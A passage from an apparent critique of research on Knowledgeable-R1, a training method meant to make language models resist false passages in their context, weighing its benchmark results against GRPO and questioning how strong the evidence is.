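The second condition is that the test passages resemble the training passages. The researchers trained and tested Knowledgeable-R1 on matching parts of ConFiQA, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect passages. They then varied the share of correct passages in training and repeated the multi-hop test.

| Right passages in training | GRPO: right | wrong | Knowledgeable-R1: right | wrong |
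|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.56 | 26.94 | 75.08 | 43.94 |
| 75% | 74.92 | 20.03 | 73.76 | 29.29 |
| 99% | 73.60 | 14.31 | 72.11 | 17.34 |

The paper takes the last row as evidence that the model learns to recognise unreliable context, not just how often passages are wrong. This evidence is weak, because training with 99% right passages raised the score with wrong passages by only about 4 points from the untrained model's 13.47%, compared with 30 points when half were right. The lead over GRPO with wrong passages also fell to 3 points, or 18 questions. If 99% of passages in actual use were also right, GRPO would score about 1.4 points higher overall.

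However, a simple shift in trust doesn't explain the table either. Both accuracies fell for both methods, but accuracy with right passages should have risen if seeing more of them had merely made the model more trusting. One possible reason is that right passages are often too easy to teach the model much, because under GRPO the model learns no more from a group of replies that all succeed than from a group that all fail.

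Training on altered passages could also teach a model to detect the alterations, so Knowledgeable-R1 needs to be tested on correct passages with similar edits. Its accuracy fell by only 4 points when the number of false passages rose from one to eight, but those passages came from the same benchmark.

Tests on other data gave mixed results. After training on HotpotQA, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by about 4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, with both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On a third, MuSiQue, it matched GRPO with Qwen and trailed it by 1.9 points with Llama. The passages in these datasets are incomplete or partly irrelevant rather than false. Balanced persuasion training on one trivia dataset reduced the misinformation that Llama-3.1-70B adopted on three others. The Llama model that Huang and colleagues trained also resisted wrong passages in several styles, including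 real Reddit posts. These last two tests measured only resistance, so they don't show whether the models would still accept a correction from an unfamiliar source.
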